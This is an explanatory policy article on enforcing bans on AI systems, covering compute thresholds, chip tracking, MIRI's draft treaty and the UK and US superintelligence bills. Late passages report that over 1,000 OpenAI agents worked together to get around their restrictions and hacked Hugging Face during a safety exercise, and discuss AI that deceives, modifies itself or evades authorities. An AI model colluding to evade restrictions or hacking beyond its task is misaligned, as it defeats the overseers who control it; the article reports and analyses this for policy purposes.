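# Enforcing bans on AI systems: detecting development, policing use, and the option of a licensing regulator

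## What an AI ban forbids and what enforcing it involves

An AI ban forbids people to create a certain kind of artificial intelligence, or to use AI for a certain purpose or in a certain place. A few such bans are already law. The European Union, for instance, prohibits AI systems that score people unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed a much broader ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most tasks. Enforcing any ban requires someone to notice breaches and someone with the power to stop them. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether governments could do that for AI, how closely they would have to watch companies and citizens, and whether a permanent regulator that issues licences and sends inspectors would work better.

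### Bans on building and bans on using

A development ban prohibits anyone from creating a certain kind of AI system, so a company that builds one breaks the ban even if it never gives outsiders access.

A use ban forbids using AI for a particular purpose or in a particular place, though the software itself may be lawful. The same model could draft a hospital's letters and produce forbidden social scores, and only the scoring would break the rule. EU law forbids both selling and using AI systems for the prohibited practices, so a manufacturer can also be in breach. These prohibitions still count as use bans because a system's purpose is what makes it unlawful.

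The distinction between developing and using AI matters a great deal for enforcement, because a ban on development has far fewer possible offenders. Only a few companies have the computing power and tools to develop a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time), according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Anyone with a phone can use AI. Success in policing a handful of laboratories would therefore be poor evidence that anyone could police a billion users. A government that failed to stop pupils using chatbots might still be able to find a giant training project.

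### Who enforces a ban, and over whom

Enforcement happens at three levels, and the enforcer's powers change from one to the next.

Governments have no common police force, so they have to check on each other. No treaty forbids superintelligence. The nearest current example is a British attempt to reach a looser agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants agreement that humans must keep control of AI systems and that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. In September, more than 70 members of the UK Parliament had asked him to go further by backing a domestic ban on superintelligence and using the same presidency to pursue an international one (Stan, *70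 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

A state has far more power over firms and people inside its borders. It can demand documents, search premises, levy fines and imprison people. The EU's AI Act is the current example. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act's prohibitions on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

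An organisation can also impose a ban on its own staff or students. Some schools forbid pupils to write coursework with a chatbot, and some employers forbid staff to put confidential files into public AI services. A school can't obtain a search warrant or fine anybody, but it sets the tasks, can watch pupils do them, and can withhold the grade.

The levels depend on one another. A treaty binds governments, which must then pass laws that bind companies, whose managers must control what their engineers do. National laws can also depend on a treaty, since a government may hesitate to restrain its own firms while foreign ones carry on. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the US bill, acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an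 international agreement.

### How a model comes to exist, and how it runs

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. A computer uses the current weights to predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems.

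Running the model is a separate activity from training it. The weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to calculate an answer to each user's request. One answer takes almost no computation compared with training, but a company serving a popular model to millions of users may need as many chips as it used for training.

Both activities need compute, the capacity to do enormous amounts of arithmetic. Specialised chips supply it by performing many multiplications at once. Analysts often measure a site's compute in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip, even if the site contains other chips. The data centre provides electricity, cooling and the fast connections that let thousands of chips work on one model together.

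The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, each of which is one FLOP. For most language models a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of text fragments processed)

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text would take an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. An H100 in practical use performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a single chip would need about 475 years. Ten thousand of them would finish in about two and a half weeks.

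That arithmetic explains why regulators count in FLOP instead of chips or months. A developer can use a tenth of the chips for ten times as long and do the same total computation. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they ran can also calculate the most compute the site could have used for training. A law can therefore set a compute threshold above which a training run is forbidden, needs a licence or is monitored. The weakness of such a threshold is that FLOP don't measure a model's capability. Better methods produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold will allow increasingly capable models.

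The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five other reasons for enforcers to focus on compute. Frontier training requires it, and the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are easy to spot. Chips can't be copied the way data and algorithms can, so a supplier can withhold them. Their capacity can be measured. The supply is also concentrated, with a single manufacturer, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board is less hopeful about inspecting the models themselves, because current techniques for understanding a frontier system's inner workings are not reliable enough to prove anything about it to another party. Much of the case for monitoring hardware depends on this limitation, since the size of a training run would matter much less if inspectors could determine a model's capabilities by examining it directly.

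### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Training produces a file. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, the file would take up around 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers and sells access, it can refuse a customer, add a safeguard, or switch the model off, and a government can order it to do any of these.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The copies work without any connection to the developer, and deleting the original does not affect them. Their owners can duplicate them, carry them across borders, and retrain them to remove safeguards. If a ban comes into force after release, the authorities can still punish people for using or sharing the model, but they can't recall the copies. The same is true of weights that have been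 stolen and passed on. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in the UK's AI rules.

### The four steps of enforcement

Enforcing any ban means defining the forbidden thing, detecting it, attributing it to someone and imposing a sanction. AI makes trouble at each step.

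A definition has to let a developer know in advance whether a project is banned, and let a court decide afterwards. If it fails, careful firms abandon harmless work and careless ones argue that the rule never applied to them. Superintelligence is hard to define this way because its defining feature is what the finished system can do. The sponsors' summary of the American bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), describes the bill as covering systems that exceed human ability, without mentioning those that match it. A model that only equalled people would be illegal if the text included "match" and, on that test at least, legal if it didn't. The British draft, ControlAI's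 *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, instead defines superintelligence by whether a system could seriously damage national security by overriding or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Testing for that directly would be dangerous, so lawmakers add stand-ins that an official can measure earlier, such as compute.

Unless violations can be detected, a ban restrains only people who would have obeyed it anyway. Most of the technical work has gone into detection, which is generally called verification when one party checks that another is keeping a rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes four methods: audits by people with access to the developer, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that produces verifiable records of its own activity, and legal protection for employees who report what they know. The European Commission already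 runs a confidential whistleblower tool, but experts disagree about whether hardware good enough to use between rival states can be built. The most optimistic estimate is that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible.

An authority may know that a breach has happened without knowing who did it. A satellite photograph can show a data centre but not which tenant is training what inside. A deepfake made with an open-weight model may be obviously fake, but its maker may be anywhere. Attribution between states is also political, because an accused government can blame a private company, or deny everything and challenge its accuser to disclose how it knows. An authority that can't attribute a breach must either punish nobody or risk punishing the wrong person.

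Sanctions range from a failed assignment to a fine, a prison sentence or, between states, trade restrictions. Both bills against superintelligence include long prison terms for individuals. With a dangerous training run, however, halting it is more urgent than punishing those responsible. The House of Commons committee lists the lack of a "power to stop" among the gaps it found in the UK's rules. Without that power, officials could define, detect and attribute a breach but could not stop it.

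### When a ban deters

Authorities never catch everyone, so a ban has to work mostly on people who decide not to try. The basic condition for that is simple. A would-be offender who weighs costs against benefits will hold back if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose a company expects a forbidden training run to earn it £40 million more than its best lawful project, and the fine is £100 million. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected penalty is £30 million, so breaking the law pays. If inspectors raise the chance to 50%, the expected penalty becomes £50 million and breaking the law no longer pays. Parliament could get a similar result without hiring inspectors by doubling the fine, which would raise the expected penalty to £60 million even with a 30% chance of detection.

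A company pays only if the authority notices the breach, traces it to the company and successfully imposes the penalty, so "detection" has to cover all three steps. Suppose the authority notices 60% of breaches, traces 70% of those, and wins 70% of the resulting cases. The chance that an offender pays is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29%. About seven in ten offenders escape the penalty, even though the authority succeeds more often than not at each stage.

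Raising the penalty can deter cheating only up to a point. A firm can't pay more than it has, which is one reason for threatening its executives with prison. The gain from cheating may also be huge, or seem so to the people deciding. A government that believes a rival is about to build a decisive weapon will not be deterred by trade sanctions. Such a government cheats partly to protect itself in case the other side cheats, so verification can also help by letting honest parties prove that they are complying. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts this confidence-building as a purpose of verification, alongside detection and deterrence.

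Timing is another problem, probably the most serious one for development bans. The condition above can be met by a penalty after the fact, which is good enough for a pupil's essay. But if a superintelligent system would be as dangerous as the sponsors of these bills believe, a conviction after someone had built it would do very little good, and enforcers would have to find the project while it was still under way.

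### Where the law stands in December 2026

The EU prohibitions are in force and enforceable. The bills against superintelligence are not law.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled their proposal on 23 September. It would also pause development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Fortune described it as unlikely to pass in the outgoing Congress, which Republicans control.

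On 8 September, the UK Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government declined to support it, saying it was not the "right approach", but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The bill's second reading, normally the first full debate, was due on 13 November. Burnham's announcement at the end of that month included international guardrails but no ban.

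Supporters of a development ban say governments can enforce it because frontier training needs scarce chips in large, visible sites. Critics of relying on a ban reply that hidden, foreign and ever cheaper projects would evade it, and that preventing this would require an unacceptable amount of surveillance. Advocates of licensing would let firms build AI systems under certain conditions, with a permanent regulator issuing permits and carrying out inspections, much as environmental agencies do with factories.

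They part on five questions:

- Can an authority find forbidden AI development, and find it in time?
- Can a state, a school or an employer police a ban on using AI?
- How much surveillance would enforcement take, and who would come under it?
- Have permits and inspections worked for the environmental agencies that advocates of licensing hold up as a model?
- Should the job go to a new regulator for AI alone or to bodies that already exist?

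## The case that a ban on building can be enforced

People who want to ban superintelligence think governments could enforce the ban because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. An authority that knew where the chips were and what they were being used for would not need to watch everyone who might like to build one. The most detailed plan of this kind is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty article by article and explains the drafting choices. A British bill from ControlAI and an American one from Sanders and Casar would put similar prohibitions into national law.

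These campaigners all believe that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control. MIRI doesn't think a licensing regulator would help, because the regulator wouldn't know either. MIRI concedes that a ban is not usually the best response to a dangerous technology, but it considers even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and many experts put the risk at around that level.

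They also want to act before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because until then inspectors only have to control training. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control every computer that could run it, which would mean much more intrusive monitoring.

### Why the chips are a good place to start

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC manufactures most of them on versions of a single process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Those plants need lithography machines that only ASML makes. The chips also need a special kind of fast memory, a market that two or three firms dominate. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count most new AI chips as they were made, and a country would find it very hard to build its own secret supply chain. China is a partial exception because its emerging chip industry already produces some notable AI chips.

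Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track than new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that these older chips matter even if new production soon far outnumbers them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. If 50,000 missing chips are enough to train a forbidden model, accounting for millions of others doesn't remove the danger. Governments would have to find the old chips as well as count the new ones.

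### The training limits

The United States and China would lead the treaty organisation and form its first Executive Council. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto a decision by the technical body that runs the system day to day. The proposal includes China on the view that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

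The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Compute used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than two years |

These times assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At a more typical rate of 4 × 10¹⁴, the chips would take about five years to reach the forbidden level.

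The upper limit is low. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need six times as much compute as the limit allows, while a 16-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would just fit. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already exceeded the limit when it used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below existing practice because nobody can predict how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. They would rather limit a model's capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably measure those before training.

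For a run in the middle band, the developer's government would have to notify the technical body before training began and give it the code, an estimate of the compute and supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could also ask for copies of the partly trained model, and could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology could get exemptions, even above the upper limit.

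Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are open-weight, so no treaty could stop people from running them. The draft instead forbids anyone to train an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP. This limit would let people adapt an old model to a particular job, but not build a much more powerful one from it.

### Bringing the chips under control

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find and declare these groups. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction, so nobody could hide chips by pretending to scrap them.

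Private companies could keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they were and be open to inspectors. The owner of a smaller group of chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them over the internet, much as cloud customers already do.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would reach the limit. But a determined cheat might own several smaller groups. Twenty-four groups of 16 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month if they worked together without losing any speed. The draft therefore counts chips as one group if they share a site, have fast links between them or work on the same job.

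Small groups are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and a factory that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could normally buy chips from each other but not sell them to non-members, which would give governments a reason to join. The rules for manufacturing equipment would be stricter, because a chip usually lasts only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country for many years after that country left the treaty. The Executive Council could also cap total production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

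### Telling training from running

The treaty would let people keep using existing AI models, so inspectors would need to know whether a chip was being used to answer users' questions or to help train a new model.

The connections between chips offer the best clue to whether they are training a model or running one. When many chips train a model together, each one processes different text and calculates its own adjustments to the weights. The chips have to combine those adjustments before they take the next step, and they repeat this many thousands of times. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of adjustments takes up about 200 gigabytes, which a link carrying 25 gigabits a second would need about a minute to transfer. Running a model demands much less of the connections, because the few chips that hold one copy have to communicate quickly with each other but don't need to exchange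 adjustments with thousands of others.

The technical body could use this difference to prevent training as well as detect it. If the site had only slow cables between small groups of chips, it could still serve users, but training a large model there would be impractically slow. This works with 2025 training methods. Because someone might invent a way to train well over slow connections, the draft bans research on that.

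Inspectors could also measure a site's electricity use, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips had been used for, and the technical body could rerun some of the declared jobs to check that the results matched. Cameras and resident inspectors would make it harder to tamper with the equipment. If too much doubt remained, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

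Devices built into the chips might eventually do much of this work remotely. Scher and colleagues think secure versions need another two to five years of development, so their plan starts with people on site.

A more serious weakness of the plan is that an inspector can know a chip is running an old model without knowing what the model is working on. If existing models could do enough AI research to help create a superintelligence, running them would be dangerous as well. The authors thought that models did not obviously have this ability in August 2025, but warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improved. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a government should recheck that judgement before relying on it.

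### Why some research would be illegal

Limits on compute would gradually stop working if researchers kept finding better ways to use it. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Monitors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, until even home computers were a concern. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

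A breakthrough could also suddenly undermine the limits. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, a reduction that would ordinarily take nearly two years.

The draft therefore restricts work on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. The technical body would prohibit some of this research and allow the rest under supervision. Researchers could still use AI to diagnose disease, discover drugs or model the climate, as long as their work didn't advance AI's general abilities. By the draft's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

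Scher and colleagues reluctantly propose restricting research, which they say is "normally a bad idea". Their closest precedent is a 1946 American law that made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, created it. The precedent is uncomfortable because the law may violate free speech. The Supreme Court might have ruled on this in 1979, but the government dropped the case, and the question is still open.

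### When a country breaks the rules

Any unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so other governments would not have to prove the developer's intent. A dispute procedure would come first, to avoid unnecessary confrontation.

Members would then begin with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, wording that could cover military force. Scher and colleagues compare these measures to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. They also consider a single superintelligence built by a country outside the treaty as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

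The threat to disable a data centre could deter governments that would put up with sanctions, because losing the site would take away the advantage they hoped to gain. That is another reason to gather chips in known places, where other countries could find them quickly. The drawback of keeping chips at all is that a cheat could use them to move fast. If governments destroyed all AI chips and the factories that made them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. The proposal is still to keep the chips, on the grounds that they are useful and that monitoring can work.

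Rival governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Washington and Moscow carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of the START I nuclear treaty. Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show a measure is possible, not that it would succeed here. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without joining it, and North Korea, a former member, acquired them too. That could count as a good record for a nuclear treaty, but a treaty against superintelligence would need a perfect one if its proponents are right about the danger.

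### How long the treaty could last

MIRI wants the halt to continue until researchers have worked out how to control superintelligence, which could take decades, but acknowledges that it might not last that long. A member country could run a secret project, or a country outside the treaty could get ahead. Leaders might eventually think a hidden project was so likely that they would do better to abandon the treaty and build a superintelligence themselves.

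Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. Governments could also abuse their control over chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think unrestricted development poses a greater risk of tyranny, since it could leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of between one and ten people.

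They believed in 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and that delay would weaken it. They also said that the political will did not exist, so they proposed reaching the full ban in stages, starting with transparency measures.

### The British bill in practice

ControlAI's draft bill applies the same thinking to one country. The group wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel introduced a version in September. The definition Pinsent Masons quoted from that version matches the draft's, except that it uses "capability" instead of "capabilities". Other clauses may have changed.

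The bill restricts both superintelligence and what a developer would need to build it. It names compute as a resource for the government to monitor. It also lists four skills that are dangerous in an AI system that can use them without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. The bill also bans work on automating AI research.

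Suppose a British company secretly starts to automate AI research, using chips it rents from a data centre. The Home Secretary could designate the data centre's operator as a regulated provider, though the largest suppliers would get priority. The operator would then have to record who its customers were, how much compute they used and, as far as it knew, what they used it for. It would also send the government regular figures on its largest customers. Any supplier of compute, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the ban.

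The Home Secretary could respond with a challenge inspection. The draft requires reasonable grounds for suspicion but no court warrant, and inspectors could visit firms with monitoring duties even without suspicion. They could enter business premises, but not homes, at a reasonable time, and could copy records, demand explanations and test the company's AI systems. They could also bar the company from watching or recording the tests, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them in future.

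If the work created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence, the Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice ordering the company to stop, or to switch off particular machines. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction, even if no law had been broken, if an AI system's hacking ability, for example, was approaching a level that threatened national security. The direction would last for up to six months, and the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it. Anyone who ignored either order could go to prison for up to two years. These clauses would give the government the "power to stop" that the House of Commons committee found missing from British law.

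The main offences would carry up to life in prison. They cover developing a superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, and deploying or operating one. Deliberately working to automate AI research would carry the same penalty. Developers could not defend themselves by saying they had meant to do good or had followed a voluntary safety code. If their work had significantly improved one of the four dangerous skills, the court would presume that there had been a substantial risk of superintelligence. A firm that merely failed to take the required precautions would face a fine.

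Employees could be guilty too. To escape liability, an engineer who had worked on a forbidden project would have to show that they had not intended to break the law, could not reasonably have known they were breaking it, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid doing so. They could get immunity by reporting the project in good faith, if they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The government would have to provide anonymous reporting channels and make retaliation a crime. People who informed on others before they were investigated themselves could also get reduced penalties. These rules should raise the chance of detection, because anyone on the project might report it.

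The timing needs fixing, however. The offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, but the government would have six months to write the whistleblower rules. For up to three months, engineers could face life in prison without knowing how to report their employer safely.

### Why fines are not enough

The largest basic fine for a company is £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A firm with a turnover of £20 billion would face at most £2 billion. If it expected a forbidden project to earn £10 billion, that fine would not deter it, even if it was certain to be caught:

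100% × £2 billion < £10 billion

A court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover while the offence continued. For this firm, that is about £2.7 million a day, or £1 billion a year, so the daily fines would take eight years to make up the missing £8 billion. Fines would deter a start-up even less, because if its turnover was below £180 million, the basic fine could not exceed £18 million, however much money its investors had put in.

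Forfeiture is a much stronger deterrent. After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the model, its training data, its code and the hardware. It would then have to order their destruction, except for anything it needed to keep as evidence. A company that was caught would lose the £10 billion project as well as paying the fine. If *p* is the chance of being caught and convicted, the project is no longer worthwhile when

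*p* × £2 billion > (1 − *p*) × £10 billion

This is true when *p* is above 83%. If the company also lost £5 billion worth of hardware, the threshold would fall to 59%. The calculation assumes that the authorities act before the company has made its money, and that nobody has hidden a copy of the model.

The threat of prison is meant to deter people whom even these losses would not. An executive can't pass a sentence on to shareholders, and the law would apply equally to the founder of a start-up with no revenue. Some people might still risk prison for the chance to build the most powerful technology in history, so the suspension powers are there to stop them before they finish.

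The British bill would apply only where a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. It could cover anyone who directed that work, but not a project carried out wholly abroad. It would therefore require the government to seek a worldwide ban and convene an international ministerial meeting at least twice a year.

### The American bill

Sanders and Casar would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the ban would cover systems with superhuman abilities and any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also cover systems with certain warning signs. Roll Call's examples are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. The new federal department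 would write the safety rules that would end the pause on other advanced development, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a term that normally means forced dissolution. This would deter a large company far more than the British fine. For a firm worth $500 billion, even a 10% chance of dissolution is an expected loss of $50 billion.

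The sponsors see no point in waiting for companies to restrain themselves. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all said they would pause or delay work if their technology outran their safeguards, but none has taken meaningful steps to honour that, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The announcement also says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had been working together to get around its restrictions. If that is right, a company may not notice a dangerous development in its own systems quickly enough to report it, so inspectors would need to test those systems themselves.

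### The prospects for both bills

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the American bill, according to Cappelletti. But unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January. They would also need President Trump's support or enough votes to override his veto. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he describes its development as a race that America must win. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares many of the sponsors' fears, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

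British MPs often introduce bills without government support to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out. Sobel also wants to advance a global ban. In PoliticsHome, he called superintelligence an international security problem and said that Britain was well placed to lead the search for such a ban.

Inspections may be easier to agree on than a ban. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". That would fall far short of MIRI's treaty, but would resemble the first stage of MIRI's plan.

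## The case against relying on a ban

Many opponents of a ban on superintelligence agree that AI could do serious harm, but they doubt that a ban would prevent it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the US Senate in 2023 that America needed an AI agency, but he opposes the Sanders and Casar bill. Free-market think tanks such as the R Street Institute oppose it too.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without anyone regarding them as a rival species. They still expect rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) predict that highly capable models will remain widely available. If they are right, a country that had relied on preventing such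 models from existing would be badly prepared when one appeared.

### Defining what is forbidden

Suppose a law banned any AI that could cause human extinction. A prosecutor could not prove for certain that a system met that description until the disaster had begun, when a conviction would be useless. Until then, a company could keep improving its models, insist that each one was safe, and pay lawyers to argue about what the ban covered. Multinationals often treat tax law this way, staying just within the letter of the law and paying far less than legislators intended.

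Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the amount with a threshold. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for superintelligence.

The American bill tries to set its limit earlier by comparing AI with people. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it covers any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Whether the best models of late 2026 already qualify depends on which people a court compares them with. They almost certainly qualify if the comparison is with an ordinary adult, since they write software, translate dozens of languages, and answer questions about law, medicine and physics better than most people can. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill.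 Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can.

How AI compares with leading specialists is less clear. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

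A model might beat the average adult at 90 out of 100 kinds of work, the average professional at 60 and the best specialist at 20. The sponsors' summary doesn't specify which of those comparisons matters, or how many tasks count as a broad range. The developer would also have to guess what customers could get the model to do with extra tools or a little retraining. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the proposal naive about the difficulty of measuring AI against benchmarks, and fears that authoritarians could exploit the rules. An official might, for instance, choose a comparison that bans one company's model but allows a friend's.

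The British test, which depends on whether a system could override or evade the authorities, probably excludes today's models, since none has publicly shown that it could. But a developer would struggle to know when a new model met the test. The result might also depend on how the developer ran the model, because a thousand copies working together could evade police who would easily stop one.

### Banning the warning signs instead

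Supporters of a ban can reply that the law should forbid the abilities that lead to superintelligence, so that it applies before superintelligence exists. Both bills do this, but the American one could also cover current AI systems. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill's full text lists six "precursor" characteristics and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. These include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. In their press release, the sponsors said that current models have both abilities.

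The research test could be hard to apply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with research accounted for most of the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have been below 1.5 without that help, so AI sped up progress by more than a third. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether that counts as "greatly". Reason points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier, so the sponsors' description would make today's leading models illegal. A developer could answer that the rejected research papers suggest AI can't yet do the whole job.

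The sponsors may not see this as a mistake, since they also want to pause advanced development. According to their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so some models might survive in a weakened form. But a ban on possession reaches well beyond the laboratories, because everyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of the six characteristics could be breaking the law. Representative Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" covering only AI that designs and builds better AI. That would make the ban narrower, but legislators would still have to define what it covers. The present bill uses the usual term for this process, "recursive self-improvement", once and does not define it.

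The British precursors have a similar problem. One of them is hacking without meaningful human direction. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents worked together to get around their restrictions during a safety exercise, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Under the draft, a British developer that significantly improved on that ability would be presumed to have created a substantial risk of superintelligence. The presumption might be sensible, but it would affect ordinary cybersecurity research as well as attempts to build something uncontrollable.

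A compute threshold avoids these arguments about meaning, because a developer can calculate in advance how many FLOP a training run will use. This is the strongest reply to the definition objection, and it is why MIRI's draft treaty relies on a threshold. But training compute is a poor guide to danger. A company could make a model more capable without using more of it, by improving its training methods or letting the finished model work longer on each question. In 2023, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* raised the question of whether a limit on size would also have to cover technologies that made small systems powerful. MIRI thinks it would, which is why its treaty also restricts research.

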